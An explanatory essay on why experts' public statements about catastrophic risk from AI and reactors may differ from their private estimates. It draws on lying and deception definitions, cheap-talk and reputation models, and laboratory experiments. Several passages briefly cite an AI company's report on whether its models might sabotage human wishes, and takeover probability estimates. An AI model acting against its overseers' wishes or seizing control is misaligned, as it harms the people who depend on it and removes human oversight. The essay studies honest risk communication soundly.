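# Public statements and private estimates: why experts disclose catastrophic technology risk selectively

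## What it means for a public and a private risk estimate to differ

Governments and the public rely on specialists to tell them how dangerous a technology is. They usually get the answer through an interview, a journal or a press office, and it can differ from what the same specialist would tell a trusted colleague. People have suspected such differences among experts on reactors, spacecraft and the climate. In September 2026 a researcher alleged in unusually blunt terms that public and private estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence differ.

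Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

Coxon's claim holds in the sense that matters only if what a speaker tells a reporter conveys a lower risk than the speaker believes in, and both risks are of the same event. Coxon named nobody and gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot check the claim person by person. He also reported careful phrasing and fear, which are separate things, and fear does not show what probability someone assigns. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that everybody dies has good reason to be frightened, and can still sincerely say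 that it probably won't happen.

An expert's private estimate is the probability or severity the expert would give if nothing but accuracy depended on the answer. Because this quantity is hypothetical, private conversations are only evidence about it. People exaggerate to friends too, and worried colleagues may reward worry. A bet on extinction would not reveal it either, since no one could collect the winnings if extinction happened. The announced estimate is the risk that a public statement conveys, in numbers or in words, to someone who takes it at face value. The gap is the difference between the two estimates, and it can run in either direction. An expert who privately estimates 10% but announces 1% understates the risk by nine percentage points, or a factor of ten. Experts can also overstate by the same amount, perhaps to raise money or get on television, by announcing 10% when their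 private estimate is 1%.

A group's public and private estimates can differ even when no individual member's do. If five researchers put the risk at 20% and five put it at 2%, their average is 11%. The public hears 2% if only the five with the lower estimate talk to reporters, and 20% if producers book only the other five. Everyone who speaks is sincere in both cases. Coxon's claim is about individuals, since it refers to "the same people", but this kind of selection could also be shaping what the public hears.

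It is also hard to find out what a group privately thinks. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), a commenter complained that public writing on AI repeatedly understated the danger. The commenter cited a 2017 summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. Based on private correspondence, the commenter believed that more than 80% of specialists would have put it above 10%. Another participant offered to bet against this claim about private views, and Carlsmith replied that it fit poorly with his own evidence.

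### Lies, true words, vague words and silence

Suppose a researcher privately puts a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction within ten years, and a journalist asks her how big the risk is.

If she answers "less than one in a thousand", she lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. She would still have lied if the true risk turned out to be one in a million, because this definition doesn't require the statement to be false.

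She could instead say "nothing on the market today could do that". She believes this, but she says it so that the journalist will conclude that the danger is small. Philosophers call this paltering, or simply misleading. Some would count it as lying, though it isn't under the traditional definition. It is much harder to catch than the lie, because a leaked memo with "10%" in it would contradict the lie but not this statement.

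An expert could also be vague and say, "there are serious risks and we work on them every day." Someone whose private estimate is 0.1% could say that, and so could someone at 60%. Numbers can also be vague. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), answered Coxon's posts by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is far more exact than most public statements by people in such jobs, but it is only a lower bound, so it would be true whether the speaker's estimate was 11% or 70%.

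Finally, she could decline to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count an omission as a lie unless the silence is a signal agreed in advance. But a passage quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it misleads someone into a false conclusion. So her "no comment" deceives if she intends the journalist to conclude that she isn't worried, and the journalist does.

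### Gaps that need no strategy

All four of those answers were choices about what the journalist would believe, but much of what looks like the same behaviour can occur without such a choice.

Often the two statements answer different questions. In October 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of whether its own models might act against human wishes in dangerous ways. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers, could agree with that judgment and still hold to his own figure of "more than 10%", because the report dealt with models in use as of summer 2025 and his figure covers whatever anyone builds over ten years. The gap between the two estimates does not by itself show that the company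 announced one thing while its own expert believed another.

A risk estimate depends on which disaster it covers as well as which date. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* charts figures that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave in 2023. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and of a takeover by systems that humans build at 15%. He also gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A reporter who prints 15% and a colleague who remembers 46% could both be quoting him correctly, because the two figures cover different outcomes.

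The remedy is to ask the same person one fully specified question (which systems, which outcome, by when) in both settings. If the difference disappears, there was no gap. But the researcher in the example misled the journalist by answering a different question from the one she asked, so it matters who changed the question. An answer about this year's product is innocent if the interviewer asked only about that product, but looks much less innocent if she asked about 2035.

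A published claim also has to meet a higher standard of proof than a bet. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% with high robustness. The commenter on Carlsmith's draft granted that a lower bound is easier to defend and is enough to justify the action. But readers anchor on the lowest number and don't learn the actual estimate. The commenter also suspected a social motive, the wish not to sound alarmist. Carlsmith replied that people can also inflate a number to err on the side of caution, and that he had tried neither to understate nor to inflate his own.

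A scientist may leave her 10% risk estimate out of a paper because she can't establish it or because she fears ridicule, and outsiders can't tell which from the omission alone. Her treatment of reassuring guesses helps distinguish the two. If she publishes only what she can establish, she will withhold unproven reassurance as readily as unproven alarm. Her standard of proof therefore can't explain the difference if she publishes reassuring guesses but withholds alarming ones.

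Public and private estimates can also differ because an expert defers to other people's judgement. TechSpot reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20%, calling it "just a wild guess". In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said that he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He gets 10 to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

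Whether Hinton's public and private estimates differ depends on why he takes other people's opinions into account. If he treats them as evidence, as he would a second medical opinion, then the lower figure he announced is also his private estimate, the one he would give if only accuracy mattered. If he lowers the number because 50% sounds extreme, his private estimate is the higher one. His explanation fits either reading, though his mention of a "plausible" figure that weighs everyone's opinion leans towards the first. A cleaner test would be to tell such a person, in confidence, that his peers are more worried than they let on. He should then raise his public figure if he defers to evidence, but he has no reason to if he is trying not to sound extreme, because his audience's expectations haven't changed.

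Risk estimates given in words are ambiguous. "Unlikely" may mean 2% to an engineer and 30% to the person reading her report. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Coxon told the BBC that there is "a strong chance" that AI wipes out humanity before long unless AI companies slow down soon. Listeners could reasonably put that anywhere from 20% to 80%. Paraphrasing can also change an estimate's meaning. The evaluation group METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) restated the company's conclusion as "very low but not negligible", omitting "fully" before "negligible". METR probably meant no change, but a careful reader might take "not negligible" as a stronger warning. Numbers can be misread too. In 2016 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning the presidency,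 and most people took this to mean that Trump would lose.

Misreadings like these create a real but unintended gap between what a statement conveys and what the speaker thinks. A researcher can check for this by asking the speaker what number the phrase stood for and asking readers what number they took from it. If the speaker's number matches what she tells colleagues, the wording failed and she didn't deliberately distort her estimate. That conclusion is harder to defend if she learns how people read the phrase and keeps using it.

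The last possibility is that the expert has no private estimate to compare with the public one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, replying to Hubinger, wrote that he did not know his probabilities on literal extinction, although he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find the narrow path between the bad outcomes (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Carlsmith did publish a best guess, about 5% by 2070, but gave a range of 0.1% to 40% and said he held the numbers very lightly. With a range that wide, an honest person could give very different figures in private and in an interview, depending on his mood.

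Such estimates can be unstable. In surveys of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed the format and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Experts' estimates may be more stable. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute that ran the research made the reasonable guess that the format mattered less to participants in its forecasting tournament, because most of the experts already had views on the subject.

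A researcher can detect this case by asking the same person the same question in private twice, some weeks apart. If the two private answers differ from each other as much as either differs from the public one, the audience doesn't explain the difference between the public and private answers. In a less innocent version, a speaker with no settled view quotes whatever figure suits the audience. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* classifies this as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for indifference to whether what one says is true.

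### A small game of sender and receiver

When these explanations fail, the remaining ones involve a speaker who anticipates the audience's reaction and an audience that knows the speaker is doing so. Game theory has terms for this, and one invented example illustrates most of them.

An engineer (the sender) has studied a reactor design and knows whether the chance of a serious accident over its lifetime is 2% or 20%. A regulator (the receiver) considers the two equally likely and will license the reactor only if he puts the risk below 10%. His prior belief, before she speaks, is the average of the two, 11%, so on that basis alone he would refuse the license.

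Now suppose that half of all engineers care about reporting what they found, while the other half want the reactor built and say "2%" regardless. The regulator can't tell which sort he is facing. In 100 such meetings, 50 concern a safe design, and all 50 engineers say "2%". The other 50 concern a dangerous design, and 25 of those engineers say "2%" as well. So he hears "2%" 75 times, and his posterior belief, the one he holds after hearing it, is

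(50 × 2% + 25 × 20%) / 75 = 8%.

That is low enough, and he grants the licence. When he hears "20%" he believes it and refuses.

This pattern is an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. An engineer who wants the reactor built would lose the licence by admitting to a 20% risk, and the regulator can't do better given how engineers talk. Her public and private estimates differ by 18 percentage points, but she misleads the regulator by much less than that, because he believes 8% when he hears 2%. Over all 100 meetings his beliefs average 11%, the same as the estimate he started with. Some of the harm falls on the honest engineer with a safe design, who says "2%" and means it but can't get him below 8%.

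The outcome depends on how many engineers slant their reports. Once four fifths of them do, a report of "2%" leaves the regulator with an estimate of 10%, and he refuses every design, including the safe ones. If all of them do, engineers with different information give the same report, which is called pooling, and the regulator learns nothing. If none do, the reports separate the safe designs from the dangerous ones, and he can believe each one.

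The engineer's stated estimate of "2%" is cheap talk, a statement that she loses nothing by making and that the regulator cannot check. Verifiable disclosure would mean handing over her test records, which she can withhold but not fake. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a belief because someone without that belief would be worse off doing it. Resigning from a well-paid post over a danger is a costly signal if a person who saw no danger would have kept the salary.

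## Unverifiable statements by experts with a stake in the outcome

The regulator in the reactor example learned something only because some engineers were honest and he couldn't tell which. Now suppose he faces a single expert who he knows has a stake in the decision, and whose statements he can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that he can still learn something from her if her interests are close enough to his, but he learns only roughly where the truth lies.

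MIT OpenCourseWare presents the standard version of the model in a 2025 lecture. The state of the world is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert sees t and sends the audience a message. The audience doesn't see t, and chooses an action y after hearing the message. It wants y to equal t, and its loss is (y − t)². The expert wants y to equal t + b, so her loss is (y − t − b)². Her message affects her loss only through the audience's choice of y. Both sides know b, which is her bias.

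For dangerous technology, t can be a risk index, meaning the level of precaution the audience would choose if it knew everything the expert knows, from 0 (do nothing) to 1 (stop the project). An expert with a positive bias b wants more precaution than that, and one with a negative b wants less. A biased expert needn't be corrupt. She may own shares in the company, or she may just care more about future generations than the audience does.

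### Why exact numbers fail and rough ones work

Suppose the expert's bias, b, is 0.05 and the audience believes any number it hears. An expert who sees 0.30 wants an action of 0.35, so she says "0.35". The audience knows her bias and could subtract 0.05, but then she would say "0.40". No fixed discount stops this because she faces no greater penalty for exaggerating more, so full honesty isn't an equilibrium.

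Now give her only two messages, "low" and "high", with the boundary between them at t₁. An audience that hears "low" does best to choose the midpoint of the lower interval, t₁/2. If it hears "high", it chooses (1 + t₁)/2. An expert who sees exactly t₁ has to be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise experts just to one side of the boundary would switch. Her preferred action must then lie halfway between the two responses:

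t₁ + b = ½ × [t₁/2 + (1 + t₁)/2], which gives t₁ = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.05, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.40. An expert who sees 0.38 would like an action of 0.43. Saying "low" leads to an action of 0.20, and saying "high" leads to 0.70. Since 0.20 is closer to what she wants, she truthfully says "low". She would exaggerate a little if she could, but her only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which would push the action well past 0.43.

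The same reasoning extends to more messages. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, and k messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)). That limit is about 0.083 for three messages and 0.042 for four, so an expert with a bias of 0.05 can use at most three. If the first interval has length x, the others have lengths x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so x is about 0.133 and the boundaries fall at about 0.133 and 0.467. For an expert who wants less precaution by the same amount, the order of the lengths is reversed, with the longest interval at the bottom.

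| Message | Range of t, expert wants more precaution (b = 0.05) | Audience's action | Range of t, expert wants less precaution (b = −0.05) | Audience's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| "middle" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| "high" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

An expert who wants more precaution than her audience is therefore least precise about high risks. Her "high" covers more than half the scale, while her "low" is quite precise. The reverse holds for an expert who wants less precaution. If a reactor company's engineer says the risk is low, the audience learns only that it is in roughly the bottom half of the scale. If he says it is high, the audience should react more strongly than it would to the same word from a safety campaigner (0.933 against 0.733). People already give extra weight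 to admissions against interest, and the model shows why they should.

The exact boundaries depend on the assumption that every t is equally likely. That assumption fits catastrophic risks poorly, since most proposed catastrophes are probably very unlikely. The division into intervals holds more generally. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and provides a correct proof.

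The model also has equilibria with less communication than this. If the expert says the same thing whatever she sees and the audience ignores her, neither gains by changing alone. Economists call this babbling. When b is 0.05, there is also an equilibrium with two messages. Both sides do best on average with three, which is a reason to expect three, but the model doesn't guarantee it. Once b reaches 0.25, babbling is the only equilibrium. This is the position of a company that wants its licence, or an activist who wants a ban, whatever the risk.

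### Imprecise but not misled

The model's central prediction is that an audience that knows the bias ends up with imprecise beliefs but isn't misled on average. With three messages and b = 0.05, the audience's average action is 0.5, the same as the average of t. It responds to "high" with 0.733 whether the truth is 0.50 or 0.95, so it gets individual cases wrong, but the errors in each direction cancel out. Its typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.13, compared with 0.29 without an expert.

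The expert doesn't get her extra 0.05 of precaution either. Her average loss is about 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if she could bind herself to report t exactly. She is worse off because the audience knows she would shade the truth if she could. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) calls the incentive to deceive "self-defeating" in this setting.

The audience might even do better to let the expert decide. Her bias would then fully affect the decision, but no information would be lost, and the average loss would be 0.0025 instead of 0.016. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) recounts a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that letting the expert decide is better whenever cheap talk can be informative at all in this version of the model. Few governments would let a reactor's designer decide about the reactor on this basis, and they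 would be right to hesitate unless they were sure the designer's bias was small.

The model's predictions about the gap between announced and private estimates are limited. Words in it have no fixed meaning, so an expert could convey "high" by saying "0.73", "I'm quite worried" or an unrelated word, as long as the audience knew the code. The model can explain vagueness, since an expert who says "there are serious risks" and won't give a number may be saying the most precise thing that her audience would believe. But it can't explain why she would announce 1% when she believes 10%, because that requires the literal meaning of the number to matter to somebody.

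### When lying has a price

Kartik keeps the original set-up but assumes that misreporting hurts the expert herself. The harm might be a penalty if an auditor catches her, the work of falsifying data, or her own dislike of lying. In his main example, an expert who sees t and claims m loses k(m − t)², where k measures how much lying hurts her.

If b is again 0.05 and k is 1, a lie of a given size hurts her as much as a wrong decision of that size. Over most of the scale, she then claims about 0.05 more than the truth. When she sees 0.30 she says "0.35", and the audience subtracts 0.05 and believes 0.30. The escalation now stops, because at "0.35" the harm to her from lying slightly more would equal the benefit to her from the extra precaution. If lying hurts her only a quarter as much, the exaggeration rises towards 0.20, four times the actual disagreement about what to do.

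This equilibrium is a nuisance for everyone. The expert bears the burden of lying but deceives nobody. She can't stop, because the audience would take an honest "0.30" to mean 0.25. People will likewise underreact to an unusually scrupulous expert in a field where everyone else exaggerates.

She also can't exaggerate without limit, because no claim can exceed 1. With these numbers, every expert who sees a t above roughly 0.93 says "1", and the audience can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that some pooling at the top remains however large the penalty for lying is, as long as it is finite. For experts who want less precaution, the pooling is at the bottom, and those whose private assessments run from 0 to 0.07 would all say that there is no risk. An audience should therefore not take that statement literally, even from someone who finds lying quite painful.

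For these statements, the theory predicts a gap between what experts say publicly and what they privately believe. The gap is in the direction of the expert's bias, grows with that bias, and shrinks as the deterrents to lying get stronger. For catastrophic risks, those deterrents are probably weak. Nobody can check an expert's private estimate the way an auditor checks a company's accounts, and a disaster she calls unlikely may not happen for decades even if she is lying. The remaining deterrents are mostly her conscience and the chance that a colleague repeats what she said in private.

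### Credulous audiences

The literal number could also matter because some listeners believe it. Kartik and colleagues had stock analysts in mind, whose recommendations sophisticated investors discount and others take at face value. Suppose that a fraction q of the audience is credulous and the expert cares about the average response. She then claims

m = t + b/q.

If half the listeners are credulous and b is 0.05, she exaggerates by 0.10. The sophisticated half works out the truth and responds with t, while the credulous half responds with t + 0.10. The average response is t + 0.05, which is what she wanted, so deception benefits her, unlike in the original model.

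An expert exaggerates more when fewer listeners are credulous. If only one listener in ten is credulous, she has to overstate by 0.50 to move the average belief by 0.05, and the credulous tenth end up with beliefs that are off by 0.50. Teaching people about expert bias could therefore leave those who remain credulous worse off. The formula applies only to a scale with no upper limit, such as a share price or a death toll. On a probability scale, she would reach the limit and report 100% for many different private estimates, as in Kartik's model.

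If everyone correctly discounts what a firm's experts say, the firm gains by removing their conflicts of interest, because their statements then become more informative. But if some listeners are credulous, the firm profits from the conflicts and may prefer to keep them. Kartik and colleagues use this to justify rules that separate a financial firm's research division from its investment-banking division. The argument also applies to a company whose safety staff and publicists answer to the same boss, at least if the public takes safety statements literally.

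### Two experts who want opposite things

An audience that can't trust one expert may consult a second. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modeled two biased experts who speak one after the other. They found that consulting both helps if and only if the two are biased in opposite directions.

If the experts speak simultaneously and both know t exactly, the audience can in principle learn t. Suppose one expert wants 0.05 more precaution than the audience does, and the other wants 0.05 less. If they report the same number, the audience acts on it. If the cautious expert says 0.35 and the other says 0.30, one of them is lying, and the audience has to choose an action that would reward neither of them for lying. Any action strictly between 0.25 and 0.40 would reward one of them, so the audience has to choose 0.25 or less, or 0.40 or more, even though neither expert's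 number supports such an action.

Treating a disagreement this way would be disastrous if the two experts had merely measured slightly different things. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, therefore requires equilibria to survive a little noise in what the experts observe. Under that requirement, experts no longer reveal exactly what they know and instead report only a range. Consulting experts with small and opposite biases still helps, which is a reasonable case for inviting both a company scientist and a critic to a hearing. But the noise in catastrophic-risk estimates is large, since honest specialists can differ by a factor of ten or more, and the theory is much less reassuring there.

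Experts with opposed interests can reveal more when a question has several parts. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested games in which two senders reported to a receiver on a two-part state. Each sender could report truthfully on a different part despite an overall conflict with the receiver, and receivers extracted more information from two senders than from one. Similarly, a reactor builder and an anti-nuclear campaigner might dispute the total risk while one of them has no reason to misstate which valve is most likely to fail.

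### What people do in the laboratory

Real experts' private estimates and biases are hard to observe, but an experimenter can assign both. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, did this at UCLA, mostly with undergraduates. In each round a computer drew a number s (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and showed it only to the sender, who sent a number to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most if the action matched s, and senders earned most if it was s + d, where d was the sender's bias. Everyone knew d, which Cai and Wang varied from 0.5 to 4. No two subjects met more than once, so nobody had a reason to build trust with a partner.

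The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what happened. A correlation of 1 means one number perfectly tracks the other, and 0 means it carries no information about the other.

| Bias d | Secret number and message: predicted | Observed | Secret number and action: predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
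| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory broadly predicts, messages became less informative as interests diverged. But senders with a substantial bias revealed more than the theory allows. At d = 4, their messages should have carried no information, yet they still tracked the truth to some extent. The senders were hardly candid, though, since the secret number averaged 3.25 when the message was "5".

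Receivers also trusted too much. At d = 4 they averaged 65.8 points per round, whereas in theory a receiver who ignores every message and always picks 5 would average 71.6. Senders averaged 36.9, above the predicted 29.5. The biased side therefore gained and the audience lost, even though everyone knew the exact bias. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that a forewarned audience isn't misled. Cai and Wang also found no clear learning over a session of 31 rounds.

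*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarizes 25 years of such experiments and finds good support for the prediction that senders convey less information as interests diverge, but little or none for the prediction that they report only intervals. Senders mostly add to the true number instead of giving a rough category. This looks more like the models with lying costs or credulous listeners than the original model, and it weakens the strategic explanation of vague language.

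Senders may reveal so much partly because people dislike lying. *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) found that subjects lied less when the lie would hurt the other person more. They also passed up gains that required a lie but took the same gains, at the same cost to the other person, when no lie was involved. The second result matters more here because kindness can't explain it. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) also found that Kartik's lying-cost model best fitted their data from an experiment where senders could talk for free or burn money to make themselves credible.

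Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, doubt that conscience explains most of the honesty in sender-receiver games. They put subjects into teams of two and had teammates exchange opinions about how to play, which exposed their reasoning. Most truthful messages were the sender's best move given what she expected the receiver to do, though those expectations were often wrong by the theory's standards. The subjects also reported private information to the experimenter in a separate task, with no receiver to outguess. Their honesty in that task only weakly predicted their honesty in the game.

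A good fit for the lying-cost model doesn't settle this dispute, because Kartik shows that a sender who thinks her listener may be gullible also behaves as if lying were costly, since a gullible listener would overreact to a big exaggeration. Data on messages alone can't easily distinguish reluctance to lie from expectations about the audience, so Lafky and colleagues' evidence on reasoning deserves more weight. They also describe an experiment by Sutter (2009) in which a significant share of senders told the literal truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. If experts behave like this, their candour depends on what they think of the public, and an expert who is scrupulous in her journal articles might not be on television.

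The subjects in these experiments were undergraduates playing for a few dollars. Reactor designers and heads of AI laboratories have larger stakes, which should lead to more distortion, but they also have professional norms and colleagues who know the subject, which may limit it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

### When the audience doesn't know the bias

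The most serious objection to applying these models to catastrophic risk is that they assume the audience knows the expert's bias, b. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer states this assumption explicitly and mentions unknown bias only as an interesting extension. For claims about reactors or AI, the bias is usually unknown, and people often can't agree on its direction.

Listeners interpret Hubinger's statement that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade in different ways. Some adjust the figure downwards because they think people at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Others adjust it upwards because they think employees play the danger down to protect the company from regulation. A third group suspects that people who worry about extinction choose to work on AI safety and want more precaution than most voters do. All three explanations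 are plausible, and listeners can't choose between them from the statement alone.

Correcting for an expert's bias in the wrong direction is worse than not correcting at all. In the lying-cost example with k = 1, an expert who wants more precaution says "0.35" when the truth is 0.30. A listener who takes her literally is off by 0.05. One who mistakes her for an industry apologist adds 0.05 and acts on 0.40, doubling the error. If the audience knows how likely each kind of bias is and reasons correctly, its beliefs can still be right on average across all experts, but it will be systematically wrong about each kind of expert, much as the regulator settled on 8% after hearing "2%" from an engineer who knew the risk was 20%.

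The closest laboratory evidence is discouraging. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders compete to influence a receiver, with each sender's preferences known only to that sender. Senders consistently exaggerated, the exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down. The result can't be attributed to hidden preferences alone, because the senders were also competing, but it is still relevant to public argument about AI risk, which combines the two as well.

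Audiences could in principle learn an expert's bias from her record. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies an adviser who faces a long series of listeners, none of whom know how much she dislikes lying. Each listener can compare her past advice with what happened, which gives even an adviser who is tempted to mislead a reason to tell the truth some of the time. Weather forecasters and stock analysts build up such records, but nobody has one on human extinction, and even on reactor meltdowns the record is thin. A listener could check an expert's forecasts on questions that resolve sooner, such as next year's AI capabilities, but an expert with no stake in those answers could be honest about them and still slant her estimate of catastrophic risk.

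## Experts who want to appear competent or unbiased

The biased experts in the models above care about what the audience does. Many experts also care about what the audience thinks of them, because their next job, grant or invitation to testify depends on it. Economists call this reputational concern, and it can distort advice even when the expert and the audience want the same decision. An expert may want to appear unbiased or competent, and these two wishes distort her advice in different ways.

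### When a true warning looks like bias

In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser shares her listener's goals but can't prove it. One example is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favours better relations with Cuba. She isn't soft on communism, but people who are would give the same advice, so it makes her look like one of them. Someone who warns about a technology can have the same problem.

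Suppose a minister who thinks the risk from a technology is equally likely to be high or low asks an adviser which it is. Half of all advisers are honest and report what their evidence shows, while the other half are campaigners who say "high" regardless. In 100 such meetings, all 50 campaigners and 25 of the honest advisers say "high". Only a third of the advisers who say "high" are honest, so saying it lowers the minister's belief that his adviser is honest from 1/2 to 1/3. Saying "low" raises that belief to 1, because campaigners never say it.

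A warning of high risk can lower an adviser's reputation even if she turns out to be right. Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she is honest and a 50% chance that she is a campaigner, who would warn of high risk regardless. An honest adviser's evidence is correct 90% of the time, and the minister later learns the truth. If the risk was high, 90% of honest advisers would have said so, but so would every campaigner, so his belief that she is honest falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 47%. If the risk was low, it falls to 9%. Morris proves that whenever the advice carries any information, the suspect statement lowers the speaker's reputation even if it turns out to be true.

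This can matter to the adviser even if she isn't vain. In the model, she cares only about good decisions, but a second decision follows this one. If the minister is sure she is honest, her saying "high" next time will raise his estimate from 50% to 90%. If she has given one warning that proved correct, it will raise his estimate only to 62%, and after a false alarm only to 52%. She can protect her future influence by saying "low" today when her evidence points to "high".

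With these numbers, and if losses grow with the square of the minister's error, as Morris assumes, an honest adviser should suppress her warning only if the later decision matters at least about 14 times as much as today's. She is therefore unlikely to censor herself about the worst danger she ever expects to see, and more likely to hold back a moderate warning to save her credibility for a bigger one. For example, an AI researcher might play down her worries about this year's model so that ministers will still listen to her about a more dangerous successor.

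Self-censorship also encourages more self-censorship. If honest advisers suppress half of their warnings, only a fifth of the people who say "high" are honest, so saying it makes an honest adviser look even more like a campaigner. "Low" also becomes less informative, so a false "low" does less harm to today's decision. Morris proves that if the later decision is important enough, the honest adviser's attempt to distinguish herself from the campaigners fails and the first piece of advice conveys no information.

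If half of all advisers instead work for the industry and say "low" whatever they find, hearing "low" cuts the audience's belief that the speaker is honest to 1/3, and hearing "high" raises it to 1. An honest engineer who has found a design to be safe then has a reason to call it dangerous. In this model, the direction of the gap therefore depends on which bias the audience suspects, so experts understate risks in a field known for alarm and overstate them in a field known for reassurance.

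The public suspects people who work on AI of both exaggerating and downplaying its risks. Morris briefly considers a listener who thinks bias in either direction is equally likely. If the adviser can say only "high" or "low", she can tell the truth, because neither answer is more suspect. With a finer scale, he expects statements to cluster in the middle. A researcher whose private estimate is 60% and another whose estimate is 0.1% might both say "10%", the first to avoid looking like a doomsayer and the second to avoid looking like a company spokesman.

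Honest advisers do better in the model if they can later prove what they saw, or if they like telling the truth, as some laboratory subjects seem to. Such proof is scarce for unprecedented risks, because estimates of them rest mostly on judgement. The minister's suspicion also has benefits, because it leads campaigners to say "low" sometimes to look honest. This makes their advice less biased, and the minister learns something about which kind of adviser he has. Morris finds that decisions can be better or worse overall.

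### Agreeing with others to look competent

An expert whom nobody suspects of bias may still worry about looking incompetent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers with this worry may copy one another's investments and ignore their private information. In their model, two managers decide in turn. Able managers tend to receive the same accurate information, while poor managers receive only noise, so if the two disagree, people will suspect that at least one of them is incompetent. To avoid that suspicion, the second manager copies the first, even if her own information favors the opposite choice.

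Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, note that later work produced the same herding without assuming that able managers receive similar information. On a safety panel, a second speaker who herds would endorse the first speaker's reassurance despite having found a flaw, and the audience would mistake the endorsement for an independent opinion.

An expert may shift her estimate towards the consensus even when she speaks alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, derive this from a conflict between what she believes and what she wants people to think her data showed. Suppose everyone expects a new reactor to have two unplanned shutdowns a year, but an engineer's test data alone suggest six. If the data and the general expectation deserve equal weight, her honest forecast is four.

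An expert whose data indicated six may expect the true number to be around four. If she announces four, people who assume that she is honest can infer that her data indicated six, and those data will probably look poor in hindsight. If she announces three, they will infer that her data indicated four, so she understates the problem to seem better informed about it.

This works only on people who don't expect it. Those who do won't take "three" at face value, and exact honesty breaks down much as it did for the biased expert in Crawford and Sobel's model. She can still credibly say that her data were worse than people expected, but not how much worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) shows that when evidence comes in fine gradations, full honesty fails except in special cases. The audience isn't misled on average, but it loses information, even though nobody disagrees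 about what to do. Marinovic and colleagues repeat a report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen had been surprisingly good at forecasting the economy, presumably because they had no reputation as forecasters to protect.

Experts can also protect their reputations by leaving out detail. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who can say "do this" or "do this if a certain condition holds". The condition helps only if she is competent, so including it lets people find out whether she is. In one numerical example, including the condition would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 60%, but she leaves it out if she values a perfect reputation more than about three times as much as a correct decision.

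"The reactor is safe" is simple advice of this kind. "The reactor is safe if the backup pumps have their own power supply" is more useful, but an inspector could prove it wrong. The result holds only if the expert would lose more by looking worse than she would gain by looking better, which seems realistic for someone already well regarded.

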